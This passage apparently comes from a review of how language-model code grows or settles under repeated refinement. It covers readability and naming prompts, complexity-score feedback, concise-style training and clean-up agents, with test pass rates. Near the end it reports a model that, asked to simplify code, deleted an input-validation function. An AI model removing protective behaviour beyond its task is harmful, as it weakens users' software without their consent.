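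The result does not seem limited to one model or to code it may have seen in training. Peitek and colleagues found similar trends in 17 files from projects created after GPT-5.1's training data ended. Hess's earlier master's thesis, *Analyzing Iterative Code Refinement* (2025), found the same early restructuring and later settling in 221 files with an older model. But neither study included a loop with an open-ended prompt such as "make it better", so they can't show whether asking for readability caused the code to settle.

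### Stable size, unstable names

The naming prompt came closest to stopping growth. The number of code lines and methods stayed nearly level, probably because better names don't require new structure. A narrow request can therefore limit a program's size even without mentioning length. With the prompt that emphasised comments, code lines and methods grew much as they did under the general prompt.

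However, the naming prompt stopped the growth but kept the model renaming things. In the original files, renames affected an average of 20.5% of lines per round and stayed near that level in the later rounds. The average under the general prompt was 4.9%. In the files without comments, the naming prompt's average was 30.5%. The model sometimes returned to a name it had dropped earlier. Peitek and colleagues suggest that it was choosing among several plausible names with no record of its earlier choices.

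In a larger project, renaming a public method can do more harm than adding a few extra lines, because every other file that calls the method must change too. Before the researchers could run the existing tests, they had to write a program that mapped the new names back to the old ones, because the model had renamed many of the methods that the tests called.

For the 154 files with usable tests, 1,070 of 59,489 test runs (1.8%) failed. A few failures came from the test set-up, since even the original files did not pass every test. The pass rate then fell by less than one percentage point per round. Most of the other failures involved edge cases such as empty input, and a later round occasionally fixed one.

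The share of broken programs could be higher than 1.8%, because a program is wrong if it fails even one test. There were about eight test runs per version, so if every failure had been in a different version, about 14% of the versions would have had a fault. The true figure is probably lower, since a version that doesn't compile fails all its tests at once. The researchers also didn't count superficial differences as failures, but a change such as a reworded error message could still break other software that relies on the exact wording.

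### Feedback that reports complexity scores

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics*, Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025) gave a model feedback on the complexity of its code, but they did so to make its programs correct rather than simple. They calculated 53 measures of complexity, including length, nesting and cyclomatic complexity, and identified the five that best predicted whether a model's programs would pass. If a program failed model-written tests, the model had up to five rounds to write a new one with "different values" for those five measures.

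The prompt did not specify whether the values should go up or down. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo's pass rate rose from 56% to 76%, compared with 63% for the same number of retries without the scores. GPT-4o's rose from 89% to 95%, compared with 91% without them. On the two other sets of short problems, the scores improved the final result by three points at most.

Sepidband and colleagues don't report how long the programs became. They suspect that the request usually makes code more complex, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gained the most and its failed programs tended to be too simple. A program can also score better without being shorter. In the paper's example, the corrected program has about half the Halstead effort (an estimate based on the operators and values in the code) of the failed one, but eight lines instead of five.

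Chapados and colleagues gave their agents lists of overly complex functions, which came closer to testing whether feedback restrains growth. The lists reduced total branching for most of the models, but the comparison was between separate runs, so it doesn't show that a program became simpler than its earlier version.

### Training a model to write concisely

In *ShortCoder*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, CodeLlama-7B, on 828 pairs of longer and shorter Python programs. The pairs follow ten rules, such as replacing a loop that builds a list with a one-line list comprehension, or an `if`/`else` block with a conditional expression. On HumanEval, the average answer fell 18%, from 198 tokens to 162. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 47.4% to 61.2%, though the extra training on short Python problems may have caused that gain regardless of the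 style of the answers.

Most of the rules change how the code is written, not its logic. A conditional expression can replace four lines with one, but the program still has the same two paths. Training of this kind would therefore do little to remove a needless cache or type check. Ebrahimi and colleagues addressed that problem more directly by adding deletion examples to a model's training data, but the examples also led the model to delete too much.

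The paper also compares training with prompts that ask an untrained model for shorter code. It reports far more tokens for the prompts, with 485 for the ten rules and 892 when examples are added. But these counts appear to include the prompt itself, since they rise almost token for token with its length. Subtracting the prompts leaves about 34 and 40 tokens of new text, compared with 48 for the trained model. If that reading is right, prompting with the rules produced even shorter answers than training did. The paper doesn't report how many of those answers were correct.

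ShortCoder wrote each program only once, so the experiment shows that its programs start shorter, but not whether they grow with revision. Bohr's programs also started short and then grew when the model revised them. Running ShortCoder and the original CodeLlama through the same refinement loop would show whether ShortCoder still writes short code when it revises.

### A separate clean-up pass

A clean-up pass has the best chance of reversing growth because its purpose is to revise existing code. Anthropic's *Code Simplifier* describes an agent that reduces nesting, removes redundant code and improves names in recently changed code without changing the program's behaviour. The page lists more than 346,000 installations. According to Tessl's *Anthropic open sources its internal code simplifier agent*, developers can run the agent at the end of a long session or before merging a complex change.

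The agent aims for clarity, which doesn't always mean shorter code. It replaces nested conditional expressions with clearer structures such as `switch` statements, which usually take more lines. ShortCoder's rules do the opposite, replacing blocks with conditional expressions. SkillsMP's *Code Simplifier*, an adapted copy of Anthropic's instructions, prioritizes readable, explicit code over very compact code. Remote OpenClaw's *Code Simplifier* also rules out prioritizing "fewer lines" over readability.

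The requirement to preserve behaviour also limits how much a clean-up pass can remove. The invented function that adds up the numbers in a file grew from 5 source lines to 14 when a model added a type check, an exception handler and a cache. A good clean-up might replace the handwritten cache with the one in Python's standard library:

```python
import logging
from functools import cache

@cache
def total(path):
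    if not isinstance(path, str):
        raise TypeError("path must be a string")
    result = 0
    for line in open(path):
        try:
            result += float(line)
        except ValueError:
            logging.warning("skipped line: %r", line)
    return result
```

This version is easier to read. Its cyclomatic complexity falls from 5 to 4 and its nesting depth from 2 to 1, but it still has 13 source lines. Getting back to five lines would mean removing features, and the code alone doesn't show that nobody asked for them. An agent would also need the original task, or a person who can say which behaviour matters. Allowing it to remove behaviour is risky too. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to simplify code, it deleted a function that validated user input.

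None of these descriptions gives the length of any program before and after a clean-up, or the share of programs that still passed their tests. The number of installations shows that developers want such a tool, but not that it shrinks their code. A clean-up also requires extra model calls. Nous Research describes a similar pass that runs four reviewing agents, and it advises against running the pass after every edit because of the tokens it uses.

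### Whether anything has reversed the growth

None of these experiments shows that an intervention made programs shorter, in lines of code, than they were in an earlier round. The naming prompt kept their size roughly level, while standing instructions produced a smaller or cleaner program that still grew or got worse afterward. For a loop of a few rounds, starting with a compact program may be enough, and this option has the best evidence.

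The known effects on correctness vary by method and model. With standing instructions, GPT-5.5 fully solved 38% to 45% fewer checkpoints and GPT-5.4 solved 10% to 14% fewer. GPT-5.3 Codex solved about a quarter fewer with plan-first and no fewer with anti-slop. Repeated readability requests broke a small share of tests in each round. Complexity scores raised pass rates, but only in a repair loop that began with failed programs. The effect of clean-up passes on correctness is unknown.

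Researchers could test a clean-up pass on programs that repeated refinement has already inflated. One group of agents would see only the code, while another would also see the original task and have permission to remove anything the task doesn't require. Counting lines and running hidden tests before and after the pass would show how much code each group removed and what it broke. Running five more ordinary rounds afterward would show how quickly the code grew back.
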